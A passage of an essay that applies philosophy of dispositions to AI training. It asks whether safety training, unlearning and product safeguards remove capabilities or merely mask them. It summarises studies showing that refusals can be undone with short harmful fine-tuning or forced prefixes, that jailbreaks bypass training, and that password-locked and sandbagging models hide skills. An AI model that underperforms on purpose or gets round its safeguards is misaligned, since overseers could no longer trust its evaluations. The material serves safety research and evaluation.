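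LIMO, another 2025 project, fine-tuned a larger model on 817 carefully chosen solutions, which was enough to make it very good at competition mathematics. LIMO also concluded that the model already had most of the knowledge it needed.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured how much of a small model's behaviour had to change to produce its gains from reinforcement learning. The training had raised its score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They had the original model write the solutions, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, raised the original model's score to 18.4%, about nine-tenths of the improvement. Making the original model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, raised its score to 13.2%.

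"Alright" has no mathematical content, so the improvement that comes from borrowing it looks like elicitation. The improvement from the other borrowed tokens is harder to describe that way. A weak chess player who took a grandmaster's advice on two moves in every game would win far more often, but this wouldn't show that he had been a strong player all along. Fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not reproduce the benefit, which suggests that the trained model had learned something about what to write and when.

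Zhang and colleagues also tested the sampling procedure from *Reasoning with Sampling*, which had reportedly matched reinforcement learning without changing any weights. The procedure improved MATH500 scores by two to four points, but the trained models still scored about 8 to 12 points higher. It gave no consistent gain on AIME. These results weaken the case that better sampling alone can bring out everything that training does.

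Transfer to other tasks is also evidence. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, training on one problem from one area improved the model in every area of MATH500, and the best training example raised its score on an easy set of non-mathematical questions from 48.0% to 55.8%. A geometry problem doesn't teach number theory, so the training probably brought out what the model had already learned about other subjects. Sun and colleagues' model did well on harder puzzles of a kind it had practised and on new combinations of skills, but poorly where the solution required a different idea, as one would expect if it had learned a particular skill. But broad transfer does not prove that the capability was already there, because people who learn to check their work also get better at many subjects.

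Researchers can also give the same training to a weaker network. If it improves just as much, the training probably supplied the capability. Otherwise, the stronger network must have contributed something. Training on LIMO's 817 solutions helped an older model far less than a newer one of about the same size. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) similarly found that training on one example works well only when the model already suits the task. Two models that improved a lot on some tasks improved very little on difficult logic puzzles.

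The weaker network's failure in this comparison shows that the stronger one was better prepared to learn the capability, which is a second-order disposition. It does not show that the stronger network already had the capability. A student who knows algebra can learn calculus in a term, and one who does not will probably fail the course, but the first student did not know calculus beforehand.

Giving the original weights many attempts can help show whether they already had some of the capability. In the invented example, the developer could take the flaws that only the trained version finds, have the original model try to find each one a few hundred times, and check the results with a program. If the original model finds most of them at least occasionally, the training mainly made an existing ability more reliable. If it never finds any, as with Sun and colleagues' puzzles, there is little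 reason to think the original weights had more than a readiness to learn.

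## Does safety training remove capabilities or mask them?

Developers sometimes train a model to do worse at something. In the invented example, safety training cut the share of security flaws that the model found from 20% to 5%. The training may have removed the capability by destroying whatever in the weights enabled the model to find flaws. Or it may have masked the capability, leaving that causal basis in place but stopping it from having its usual effect. The difference matters to a developer who publishes weights, because other people may be able to undo a mask.

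### Masks and antidotes

Mark Johnston's example of a mask is the protective packing around a fragile glass. The packing lets the glass survive a fall without changing its structure before or during the fall. The packing is therefore not a fink, which would have to change the glass. Alexander Bird calls such things antidotes, after the remedies that stop a poison from killing someone who has already swallowed it.

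Masks are a problem for both the simple analysis and Lewis's reformed one. Lewis requires that the glass keep its causal basis, which handles the case of the sorcerer, who would remove it. But the packed glass keeps its basis and still doesn't break when struck. His analysis therefore seems to imply that the packed glass is not disposed to break if struck, although its unpacked duplicate is.

In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis accounted for antidotes by specifying the stimulus more fully. He said a poison is disposed to kill if someone ingests it *without its antidote*. Other philosophers keep the shorter description, "disposed to kill if ingested", and say that antidotes mask this disposition. Lewis suspected that the disagreement might be "only a difference between styles of book-keeping". If so, he saw little advantage in the other style, because people who talk about masks will presumably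 agree that the poison also has the disposition he described.

This seems right about packing and antidotes. Whichever way we describe the glass, we expect it to break if someone unpacks it and then drops it. But safety training is not a circumstance surrounding the original weights. It produces different weights, and nobody can unpack them to see what is inside. To say that the new weights have a masked capability is to claim that the basis of the capability is still in them, which may be false. (Philosophers also dispute whether a thing can mask its own dispositions, but researchers can look for the basis without settling that.)

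### One set of weights, two products

A capability can be masked from outside the weights, as two of Anthropic's products show. In September 2026, the company released Claude Fable 5.1 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted people and organisations. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), these are two configurations of one model with identical weights, and Fable has additional safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) likewise describes that earlier pair as the same underlying model, and reports that Fable 5's safeguards were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

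Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards work in three steps:

1. A probe, which is a detector that reads the network's internal activity, screens all traffic and flags anything that seems related to cybersecurity.
2. A separate language model examines the flagged traffic and decides, together with the probe's verdict, whether to block it.
3. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked request instead.

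None of these steps changes the weights. They are more like a waiter putting a sturdier glass in the way of a coming blow than like packing a glass to protect it.

The safeguards have a large effect on what users can do. In one test, Mythos 5.1 turned known crashes in an old version of Firefox into working attacks in 245 of 250 attempts. Anthropic didn't report Fable's results on its cybersecurity tests, because the safeguards intervened so consistently that Fable performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. The company concluded that Fable gives no more help with such tasks than Opus 4.8 does. That is true of Fable as people use it, but Fable has the same weights as Mythos 5.1.

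The safeguards may also affect harmless work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 mostly scientific and engineering tasks, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. The gap is about twice its standard error, so chance could account for part of it. The system card doesn't explain the gap, but a blog post, *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), reports that Anthropic attributed it to the cybersecurity safeguards in a footnote to its launch announcement. This is plausible, since Anthropic says its classifiers still block some harmless requests.

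These capabilities are masked in Fable in the plainest sense, because their basis is intact and Anthropic can give a customer access to them without further training. But removing this mask leaves some safeguards in place. Mythos has the same weights as Fable, and so the same safety training, and it refused malicious programming requests about as often as other recent Claude models. Refusals also lowered its scores on some biology tests, so Anthropic took several of those scores from an earlier version of the model without the harmlessness safeguards. Even that version occasionally refused. Researchers have to study the weights to find out what training does to a capability.

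### A wrapper around an old skill

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, studied small networks on tasks simple enough that they knew what each network had learned. In their main experiment, they trained a network on several tasks, including counting how often a given letter, usually *a* and sometimes *b*, occurs in a string. They then trained it further to count only *b*s.

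In some versions of this second stage, every example string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so a network could get the right answer by counting the *a*s, as before, and adding one. When *b* had been rare in the original training, the network learned this shortcut and failed on strings that didn't follow the pattern.

Judging by its answers, the network had also lost much of its ability to count *a*s. But when the second stage of training had been gentle, a simple detector could still recover the number of *a*s from the network's internal activity. Deleting just 5 to 15 of the network's units restored the old skill and damaged the new one. Jain and colleagues call the small added step, here "add one", a wrapper.

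They also retrained such networks to count *a*s. Those that had often counted *b*s in their original training recovered within about 100 to 1,000 steps, while those that had rarely done so needed about 3,000. A comparison network, which had first learned to count *b*s, needed 4,500 steps to learn to count *a*s. For the networks that had rarely counted *b*s, then, the old skill saved only about a third of the steps.

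Jain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. Their definition of a capability makes this conclusion easier to reach. They say a network has a capability if a simple readout from any of its layers gives the right answer for every input in a certain range. By this definition, a network can have the capability to count *a*s even if no input would ever get it to report the right number. Harding and Sharadin's definition rules this out. In the experiments, fine-tuning did sometimes change the old computation when each training step moved the weights further.

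They then tried something closer to safety training. They trained small language models to write children's stories, some with a plot twist, then trained them not to write twists, and finally trained them to write twists again. For comparison, they gave the same final training to a model that had never seen a story with a twist. They had tried to train twists away in six runs, and the table compares this model with the two that started from the same level.

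| Share of stories with a twist | Before the final training | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists trained away, first run | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists trained away, second run | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never saw a twist | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The models that had once written twists relearned them faster, as expected if some of the basis for writing them had survived. But the gap is weaker evidence than it looks. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from only about 16 stories. The 13-point difference between the second run and the comparison model after 30 steps would then amount to two stories. In the other four runs, between 31% and 69% of stories still had a twist before the final training, so the training against twists had not worked very well. The better evidence is that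 the models' prediction errors on stories with twists fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the comparison model never reached.

### Preference training and offensive language

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) examines direct preference optimization, a method developers use in practice for safety training. Developers show a model pairs of responses and adjust its weights to make the better response more likely and the worse one less likely. Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2 medium, a small language model, on pairs of polite and offensive continuations.

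They had first looked inside the original model for what made it offensive, and found groups of weights that, when active, push it towards insults and swear words. Subtracting the contribution of one such group lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke offensive text, so these weights were part of the causal basis of its offensive output.

Preference training lowered the score further, to 0.208, and made the model only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. The groups of weights that promote offensive output were practically unchanged, but the rest of the network had shifted a little, and the same prompts now activated those groups less strongly. Lee and colleagues describe the capability as bypassed, and they restored the offensive output by reactivating the groups.

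The offensive groups still worked when they became active, which is much better evidence that the capability survived than how little each part of the network changed. The small changes are weak evidence by themselves because they were enough to more than halve the toxicity score.

It is less clear that "masked" is the right word. Lewis held that a glass is not fragile if it has only one of the two features needed for breaking. Swearing in response to a prompt arguably also needs two things: groups of weights that promote swear words and a route from the prompt to those groups. If the training largely blocked that route, then on Lewis's analysis the new weights lack the disposition to swear in response to those prompts, even though they have most of its basis. The experiment therefore supports the modest claim that this training removed a small part of the basis and left the rest in place.

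Swearing is also an easy case, because a model needs very little knowledge to produce an insult. It would be surprising if training had to erase anything to prevent one. The experiment doesn't show how preference training affects a long chain of skills, such as those needed to attack a computer.

### The first few words of a refusal

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the base and safety-trained versions of two open-weight models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, on 330 harmful requests. The safety-trained versions nearly always refused, and more than 96% of their responses began with stock phrases such as "I cannot" or "I am unable".

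When Qi and colleagues made the base models start their responses with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The base models had already learned from ordinary text that a response that begins with a refusal usually continues as one. So safety training could succeed almost entirely by changing how a response begins.

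Qi and colleagues went through harmful answers token by token and measured how far the safety-trained model's next-token probabilities differed from the base model's. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Getting a response past its usual opening therefore tends to bring back something close to the base model's behaviour.

Further training had a similar effect. When Qi and colleagues trained the safety-trained Llama on 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps, and the biggest changes were again in the first few tokens. Six steps could hardly have taught the model the content of its answers to hundreds of varied requests, so the original weights must have supplied most of it. For these models, "masked" describes what safety training did to harmful knowledge much better than "removed" does.

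Later research qualifies the idea that safety training is shallow. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes taking the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, inserting it partway through a harmful answer, and reading the network's internal activity at that point. A simple detector could use this activity to tell harmful text from harmless text, and the difference was clearer the further into the answer the marker came. The ordinary tokens of the answer gave a much weaker signal. So the model's internal activity still reflects whether the text is harmful long after the opening, even if this has little effect on what the model writes next.

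Researchers have also found ways to extend the effect of safety training further into a response. Qi and colleagues trained models on examples that start as harmful answers and then turn into refusals. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a method that made unsafe tokens less likely throughout a response. The total reduction was about three times as large as with standard preference training. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, it averaged 9.0 on the paper's scale, compared with 3.3 for the standard method. Shallowness therefore depends on the training method, and developers can reduce it.

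A deeper effect makes the safeguard harder to bypass, but it doesn't show that the harmful knowledge is gone, because erasing the knowledge and thoroughly masking it would both make unsafe tokens less likely. Telling the two apart requires a test that tries to recover the knowledge.

### Training a model to forget

Unlearning methods aim to remove particular knowledge, such as how to make a weapon, and leave everything else alone. *K-Bench* (2026) tests thirteen such methods and divides them into two families.

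One family of methods leaves the weights unchanged and intervenes while the model runs, for instance by altering the input or editing the network's internal activity. These methods tend to preserve the model's general abilities, but they may suppress an answer without changing how the network represents the knowledge. Like Fable's safeguards, they mask capabilities by design, because anyone with the weights can run the model without the intervention.

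Methods in the other family change the weights. Some reverse ordinary training by adjusting the weights to increase the model's errors on the unwanted material, which can badly damage its other abilities. Others train the model to answer "I don't know". Developers often test the model on the material afterwards and treat wrong answers as a sign that the knowledge is gone. The same inference would have been wrong for Jain and colleagues' counting network.

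Deeb and Roger (2024) devised a better test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* Suppose a developer has tried to make a model forget the birth years of a thousand people. The tester retrains the model on 500 of those years and asks about the other 500. One person's birth year doesn't help predict another's, so if the model now gets the other years right, the retraining can't have taught them, and the weights must have contained them all along. Retraining on a skill is harder to interpret, because the examples may teach a method that works on new problems.

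When Deeb and Roger applied the test to unlearning methods that were current in 2024, retraining recovered 88% of the accuracy the model had before unlearning. For example, a model that originally answered 80% of the questions correctly would answer about 70% correctly after unlearning and retraining. Some of those correct answers may be lucky guesses. If each question had four options, guessing alone would score about 25%, and the model in this example would have recovered about 83% of its original accuracy above chance. By either measure, the methods had mostly made the information harder to reach.

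The methods may have erased the remaining 12%, or more retraining might have recovered it. Tests like this can reveal surviving information but can't rule it out.

The 88% applies to facts that the models learned in pre-training. Deeb and Roger's results also suggest that unlearning looks more robust when researchers test it on facts they first taught the model in a short round of fine-tuning. A method that passes this easier test may therefore do much worse on what a model learned in pre-training, which is where dangerous knowledge is likely to come from.

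A more drastic option after unlearning is to train a new network by distillation from the old one, then discard the old weights. Information that the old network retained but never revealed has no obvious way to reach the new one, although training the new network to match the old one's scores for every possible token might carry over some traces. If unlearning masked a capability well, distillation could in principle come close to removing it, but the developer would have to train another network.

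### Never learning it

Developers can also leave the unwanted material out of the pre-training data. If they find all of it, the weights never acquire the knowledge directly, so there is nothing to mask or remove. The model that never saw a twist is a small-scale example. It learned twists more slowly than the models that had once written them, but after 3,000 steps, 81% of its stories had a twist, about as many as in the two runs where training had suppressed an existing skill.

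A network can learn nearly anything with enough training, so being able to relearn a capability is weak evidence that it survived safety training. A more useful test of removal is whether relearning the capability takes as much training as it would take a similar network to learn it for the first time. Filtering the training data passes this test by definition, as long as the filter misses nothing. The safety training that Qi and colleagues studied seems to fall far short, and so do the unlearning methods that Deeb and Roger tested. Jain and colleagues' results are mixed, because models that had previously learned a skill needed far less retraining in some cases, but the reduction was much smaller in others.

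However carefully developers filter a subject out of the training data, the model may still be able to answer questions about it if a user puts a textbook chapter in the prompt. The model would get the knowledge from the prompt and rely on its weights only for the ability to read and apply it.

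## Can a mask be part of the thing it masks?

The packing around a glass is not part of the glass, and a duplicate of the glass without packing would break if dropped. Safety training changes a model's weights, so every exact copy of the model includes those changes. If nothing in a thing's own make-up can mask its dispositions, then safety training that stops a model from doing something removes the capability from its weights rather than masking it.

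Philosophers call a fink or mask intrinsic if it belongs to the make-up of the thing that has the disposition. Randolph Clarke, Lauren Ashwell, Anthony Everett and Michael Fara think there are intrinsic finks or masks, while Sungho Choi, Toby Handfield and Alexander Bird deny it.

### Reactors and lactose

Handfield and Bird's *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks* is about what makes it true that somebody means addition by "plus". C. B. Martin and John Heil had suggested that such a person has a disposition to give correct sums, and that finks and masks explain the mistakes. Handfield and Bird objected that many causes of mistakes, such as a poor memory, are part of the person.

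Handfield and Bird support the objection with examples. Lewis's sorcerer only watched over his glass. Suppose he had instead enchanted it, giving the glass itself a property that would destroy its fragile structure on impact. They think this glass would not be fragile.

Their next example is a pile of uranium large enough to melt down. A fail-safe mechanism drops boron rods into the pile if radiation rises. The uranium by itself is disposed to melt down, but the uranium, rods and fail-safe together are not, provided the mechanism works. So a thing can have a disposition that a larger thing containing it lacks, and people need to say which of the two they mean.

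As an example of a mask, Handfield and Bird describe Joon, who is lactose intolerant and mixes the enzyme lactase into his milk. He is still lactose intolerant, but the enzyme masks this. Jim's body makes the same enzyme, but they think it would be wrong to call him lactose intolerant with a built-in mask. Tugby (2016), in *On the Reality of Intrinsically Finkable Dispositions*, is less sure. He points out that Jim's enzyme is outside the milk, so it could mask a disposition of the milk. The milk would then be disposed to make Jim ill, although Jim would not be disposed to become ill from it.

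Choi offers a test, which Handfield and Bird endorse, for cases where it is unclear whether a thing has a disposition. The test is whether any possible duplicate of the thing, under the same laws, clearly has the disposition. A packed glass passes because an unpacked duplicate is clearly fragile. The enchanted glass fails because all its duplicates are enchanted too. Handfield's *Unfinkable dispositions* builds on Choi's suggestion that dispositions differ from other properties in that no intrinsic fink can interfere with them.

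Defenders of intrinsic finks can use the test against their opponents. In a room where a counter-spell stops the enchantment from working, a duplicate of the enchanted glass would break if struck, so the glass seems fragile after all. Opponents could say that the glass is fragile only in that room, but then fragility would depend on a thing's surroundings, which most of them deny. Or they could say that the glass, wherever it is, is disposed to break *if struck in such a room*, which keeps the disposition intrinsic by adding the room to the stimulus.

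A jailbreak is like the counter-spell. It comes from outside, leaves the weights unchanged and stops the safety training from having its usual effect. Everyone can agree that all copies of the weights are disposed to answer when jailbroken. Whether to say they also have a masked disposition to answer ordinary requests looks like a matter of book-keeping, as Lewis suspected of the similar question about poisons and antidotes. The dispute has more substance when no prompt works and only a change to the weights would restore the behaviour.

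### Strong men, aluminium and a robot

*Powers opposed and intrinsic finks* (Kittle, 2015) describes Clarke's main examples. One is a strong man who acquires a property that saps his strength whenever he touches something heavy. Clarke thinks the man is strong until he touches it. The other is Clarke himself, aged eight or nine, who broke free of the defenders in a game of American football but dropped the ball before he reached the goal. He had the power to score, but his tendency to drop the ball masked it.

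Tugby gives two reasons for such verdicts. The strong man has the muscles that make other people strong. Also, an intrinsic fink plays the same causal role as an extrinsic one, so it is odd to accept only one kind.

Choi replies that this reasoning proves too much. Aluminium has the sort of microstructure that makes other metals rust, but it quickly forms a layer of oxide that prevents further oxidation. By Clarke's reasoning, aluminium would be disposed to rust, with the oxide as a mask, and healthy birds would be disposed to fall out of the sky. Choi doubts that there is a principled way to accept the strong man case but reject the aluminium case.

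Fara argues that an intrinsic mask has to be temporary. If lemons give someone a stomach ache, drinking a glass of milk first masks the disposition for a while, whereas a permanent operation on the digestive tract would remove it. Handfield and Bird are willing to accept this. Choi objects that a brick that kept switching between a rectangle and a sphere would not be disposed to roll while it was rectangular. A network's weights change only when somebody changes them, so the effects of safety training are permanent in Fara's sense, and a capability that the training suppressed would count as lost.

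Kittle suggests that a full description of a disposition includes its circumstances. A bird is disposed to fly in ordinary air but probably disposed to fall in a vacuum. It would be absurd to say that it is strongly disposed to do both in the same circumstances. Weak dispositions, however, can coexist. A boy running with the ball in given circumstances might count as disposed to score if he would score in 30% of such runs, and as disposed to drop the ball if he would drop it in 20%.

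Tugby answers with the example of a robot called Batfink. Its battery puts enough charge through its body to kill anyone who touches it, but a modulator disconnects the battery at the first touch. Ashwell has pointed out that such a device seems redundant if the robot has no disposition to electrocute anybody. An opponent can say that the device is needed because the robot would *gain* the disposition without it. Tugby replies that taking out the modulator adds nothing to the robot, and he thinks the mere absence of a part cannot give a thing a new disposition. He concludes that the robot must have had the disposition all along.

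He concludes that a thing has an intrinsically finkable disposition if it meets two conditions:

1. It has a part that we would ordinarily think confers the disposition.
2. Somebody could physically remove the fink without adding anything positive to the thing.

Aluminium fails the second condition, because only turning it into a different substance would stop the oxide from forming. A brick fails the first, since it has no spherical part in the ordinary sense. The bird passes, and Tugby accepts that it is disposed to fall, because it has to work constantly to stay up.

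The claim about absences is the weak point. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis allowed negative properties to be part of a causal basis, on the grounds that everybody agrees they make a causal difference to what happens. On that view, lacking a modulator can be part of what makes a robot deadly, and the opponent's answer to Ashwell still works. Tugby's conditions also imply that the whole nuclear plant, including its fail-safe, is disposed to melt down. Some people will see this as a sensible reason to maintain the fail-safe, while others will find it a strange way to describe a safe reactor.

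### Disposed both ways

Lewis accepted that finks can be intrinsic. He imagined a glass with two intrinsic properties, B and B\*. B would combine with a blow to break the glass, but B\* would make the glass lose B when struck, so the glass would survive. On his reformed analysis, the glass is disposed to break if struck, because a blow would break it if it kept B. It is also disposed not to break if struck, because of B\*. Lewis called this consequence surprising but unobjectionable, though he admitted that the glass was probably not the best example for convincing a defender of the simple conditional analysis.

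Handfield and Bird doubt that the idea of opposite dispositions is coherent, but their more useful objection applies even if it is. Suppose Saul adds 189 and 277, forgets to carry and answers 456 instead of 466. If he can be disposed to give both answers, it is unclear why the disposition to say 466 should determine what he means by "plus". They call this the privileging problem.

David Barack and Andrew Jaegle think that Lewis's glass is impossible. In *Extended Intelligence*, they argue that no system can be its own fink, as follows:

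1. If a system is disposed to respond to a stimulus in a certain way, it would respond in that way if it received the stimulus.
2. If one of the system's own parts is a fink for that disposition, the system would not respond in that way.
3. So no system has both the disposition and such a part.

Lewis rejected step 1, which is half of the simple conditional analysis. His glass would not break if struck, yet he counts it as disposed to break. The proof therefore works against him only if step 1 has independent support.

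Barack and Jaegle defend step 1 by saying that the conditional is about things as they actually are, and that "actual wires do not fink". But Lewis's circuit-breaker is an actual fink. A wire protected by one is disposed to electrocute people, yet the breaker would trip before the wire killed anybody. To keep step 1, they would have to consider how the wire would behave with the breaker disconnected and its own parts unchanged. That is close to Choi's test, which is based on how a duplicate would behave elsewhere. Lewis's glass fails this test, because B\* goes wherever the glass goes, but Lewis never accepted that dispositions must pass it. The argument states his opponents' view clearly but gives him little reason to change his mind.

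When something appears to be its own fink, it is a good habit to ask, as Barack and Jaegle recommend, whether it lacks the disposition or whether people have attributed the disposition to the wrong thing.

### Three descriptions of safety-trained weights

Prompts don't alter weights, so safety-trained weights cannot be finks for their own capabilities and at most contain masks. Lewis's argument for opposite dispositions therefore doesn't carry over, because it relies on imagining that the glass keeps B when struck. When the model is prompted, the weights do keep whatever basis they have, yet the model still refuses.

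One way to describe such weights is that part of the network has the capability but the whole does not, as with the uranium and the reactor. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, part of the network kept counting *a*s while an added step changed the answer. The added step lies outside the part that counts, so even Handfield and Bird could accept it as a mask of that part's disposition.

They do criticise a similar proposal about people. A pocket calculator with a ten-digit display cannot add longer numbers, but its processor seems able to add any numbers it receives, so perhaps some part of Saul's brain can too. They reply that a part's disposition may be rather different from the one people wanted to attribute to the whole. Without memory, the processor can only add pairs of digits. Likewise, the groups of weights that Lee and colleagues found push a model towards swear words, but could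 not write an insult on their own.

Handfield and Bird also ask why anyone should single out the processor rather than the processor plus the memory. Researchers have a better answer for networks than for brains, because they can delete the supposed mask and see what happens. Jain and colleagues restored the old skill by deleting a few units, which meets Tugby's two conditions almost literally.

Those conditions can give odd results, though. Developers often fine-tune a model by training a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, and leaving the original weights unchanged. They can publish the adapter separately or merge it into the original weights and publish a single file. The two versions compute the same function, apart from rounding, but only the first has a part that anyone can remove. It would be strange if a capability that the adapter suppresses were masked in the first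 version and absent from the second.

The second description is that the whole network has opposed dispositions, one to refuse a plain request and one to answer a jailbroken request. As with Kittle's bird, these don't really conflict because the circumstances differ. At a temperature above zero, a network could also refuse the same request 95 times in 100 and answer it the other five. Handfield and Bird find opposite dispositions much less implausible when they are probabilistic.

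The privileging problem is also easier here than in Saul's case. Capability claims are about what happens in favourable conditions, so the disposition to answer is the one that counts, even if it rarely shows. Handfield and Bird themselves say that a person can be capable of smoking without being disposed to smoke.

The remaining option is to say that the capability is gone but easy to restore. Tugby mentions Sydney Shoemaker's idea of a conditional power. Butter in the shape of a knife cannot cut wood, but it could if somebody turned it into steel, so Shoemaker credits it with a conditional power to cut wood. Similarly, if no prompt can elicit a safety-trained model's old capability, its weights would have that capability only conditionally on further training. This fits Lewis's analysis, but it puts a model that needs six steps of retraining in the same class as the butter. Distinguishing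 them requires saying how much of the capability's basis is left, which means looking again at the parts of the network.

The choice among the three descriptions has limited bearing on a developer's decision whether to publish weights, because on all three, someone who downloads the file could soon be using the capability. The choice does affect whether the developer can truthfully state that the published model lacks the capability.

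### Models locked with a password

With ordinary safety training, nobody knows beforehand how much of a capability has survived. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by hiding capabilities on purpose. In their programming experiment, they trained an open-weight model, Deepseek-7B-Coder, to solve problems well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate the poor answers of a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without using the password, and compared the results with the model's performance when given the password.

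On one account, a model *exhibits* a capability if it gives good answers to a representative range of inputs. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it with some reasonable prompt, one that doesn't itself supply the capability. For example, a reasonable prompt can ask the model to translate like a professional but cannot include a French–English dictionary. A password contains no programming knowledge, so a model that programs well only when given a password still possesses the skill without it.

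Opponents of intrinsic masks can agree that the locked weights have the capability. A copy that receives the password clearly solves the problems, so the weights pass Choi's test. There are two dispositions with different stimuli, so the experiment doesn't show that a thing can mask its own dispositions. It is useful because it tests whether a little retraining can reveal a capability that is certainly there.

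Training on demonstrations usually recovered the hidden performance. On tasks that required long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of it. One demonstration cannot teach a model to program, so nearly all of the skill must have come from the locked weights. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorise.

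Demonstrations from one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others, usually even when each area had its own password. Results on MMLU were more uneven. The lock seems to have acted more like a general instruction to answer badly than like damage to particular skills.

The failures are just as informative, because the model had the capability in those cases too. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked model ended up better than Llama but often far below what it could do with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs a way to check answers but no demonstrations. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a model so weak that few of its solutions were correct, which left little to reward. An evaluator who used only reinforcement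 learning would have underestimated the model.

The researchers worried that a lock added by fine-tuning might be unusually shallow, so they also trained small networks from scratch with the lock in place, on a toy task of applying simple functions to digits. These networks could still be unlocked, but doing so took two to four times as much data. However, the researchers had usually trained the strong behaviour shortly before hiding it, which may have made it easier to bring back than a capability that a model hides for other reasons. Their locks also follow a simple rule, and they made no special effort to make the locks resist jailbreaks.

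Some later locks disrupt a model's internal processing as well as its answers. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) describes 48 test models made from three open-weight ones (sandbagging means deliberately underperforming). The simplest lock is a prompt that tells the model to answer badly, which is an extrinsic mask because the weights stay the same. The most elaborate, called circuit-breaking, starts with a password lock and then retrains the model so that, without the password, the activity in its middle layers looks very different from before.

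Evaluators can recover some of the capability hidden by these locks without retraining the model. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes writing the first part of the model's response for it, which partially recovers the capability. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a method that adjusts selected parts of the network's internal activity to match honest answering. In an earlier comparison, direct adjustment of this kind failed on password-locked and circuit-broken models. The new method succeeds on multiple-choice reasoning but only partly on programming.

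The paper also reports that the hiding has a low effective rank, meaning it involves only a few directions in the network's activity. If so, these locks are more like a small device attached to an intact skill than a change throughout the network. This supports the view that part of the network still has the capability, at least in models whose makers meant to hide a skill, not destroy it.

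## Does a capability belong to the model or to the system built around it?

Filters, passwords and safety training reduce what a model does for its users. A scaffold can instead let the same weights finish tasks they would otherwise fail. Either the model already had the capability and the scaffold helped reveal it, or the capability belongs to the model and scaffold together.

In *Extended Intelligence*, Barack and Jaegle argue that a capability belongs to the model and the system built around it together. They define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks, and attribute it to an agent-in-context, which is an agent plus the tools, surroundings and other agents it relies on. Their minimal agent is a policy that maps situations and rewards to actions, plus whatever carries out the policy. A running language model more or less fits this description.

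### The battery, the wire and the socket

Their main example is a battery connected by a wire to a bulb socket. A bulb lights if someone screws it in, so the assembly is disposed to light bulbs. To find the smallest thing with this disposition, they check each of the three parts alone and each of the three pairs. The battery and wire together would carry a current, but without a socket it never reaches a bulb. The other five combinations fail too, so the smallest thing with the disposition is all three parts, properly connected.

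The general test works like this:

1. Suppose that some candidate, such as the battery, has the disposition.
2. Ask whether the response would follow if the candidate, as it actually is, received the stimulus.
3. If it would not, the candidate would have to be a fink for its own disposition, which Barack and Jaegle think is impossible. So either it lacks the disposition or something else has it.
4. Repeat this for other candidates, and choose the one with the fewest parts that passes.

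Barack and Jaegle apply the test to people in a story adapted from Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Otto has Alzheimer's disease but eventually finds a museum in Manhattan because the streets form a grid. Notto has the same illness and a notebook, and gets there much faster. Wotto, who has lost his phone in the woods, can only wander. They conclude that the thing that can navigate is Otto-in-Manhattan.

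However, they also say that Otto would navigate if he were placed in Manhattan, which is a conditional about Otto with Manhattan as one of the circumstances. The test doesn't determine whether the street grid belongs to the thing being tested or to the stimulus. Likewise, a charged battery in a drawer would light a bulb if someone connected it to a wire, a socket and the bulb, while a flat one would not.

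Barack and Jaegle call this problem profound. A plant needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen, but carbon dioxide is not part of the plant. They add a condition that something outside the agent is part of what has the disposition only if the smallest system needs it *and* it is not present across different types of task. Otto needs oxygen to find the museum, but he also needs it to play tennis, so the condition excludes oxygen. Strictly applied, it would also exclude Otto, since he is present in all his tasks. They reply that the question of where to draw the boundary already assumes an agent.

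They don't claim that these conditions settle every case. They also accept others using the word "agent" for what they call an agent-in-context, which suggests that the disagreement is partly about words.

### What each part contributes

Someone who thinks the model has the capability can accept everything Barack and Jaegle say about the battery and still hold that the model contributes something of its own. C. B. Martin's disposition partners work this way, since each keeps its own disposition when they are apart.

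Beverley and colleagues give a military example in which one infantryman can use GPS targeting equipment and another can operate surface-to-air missiles, so together they can engage enemy aircraft. Neither can do this alone, but each keeps his training if the army transfers him. A commander has to know what each soldier can do to work out which other pairs could do the same job.

Attributing a capability to the whole system doesn't make the capability extrinsic, because an exact duplicate of the two soldiers and their equipment, or of a model and its scaffold, would have it too.

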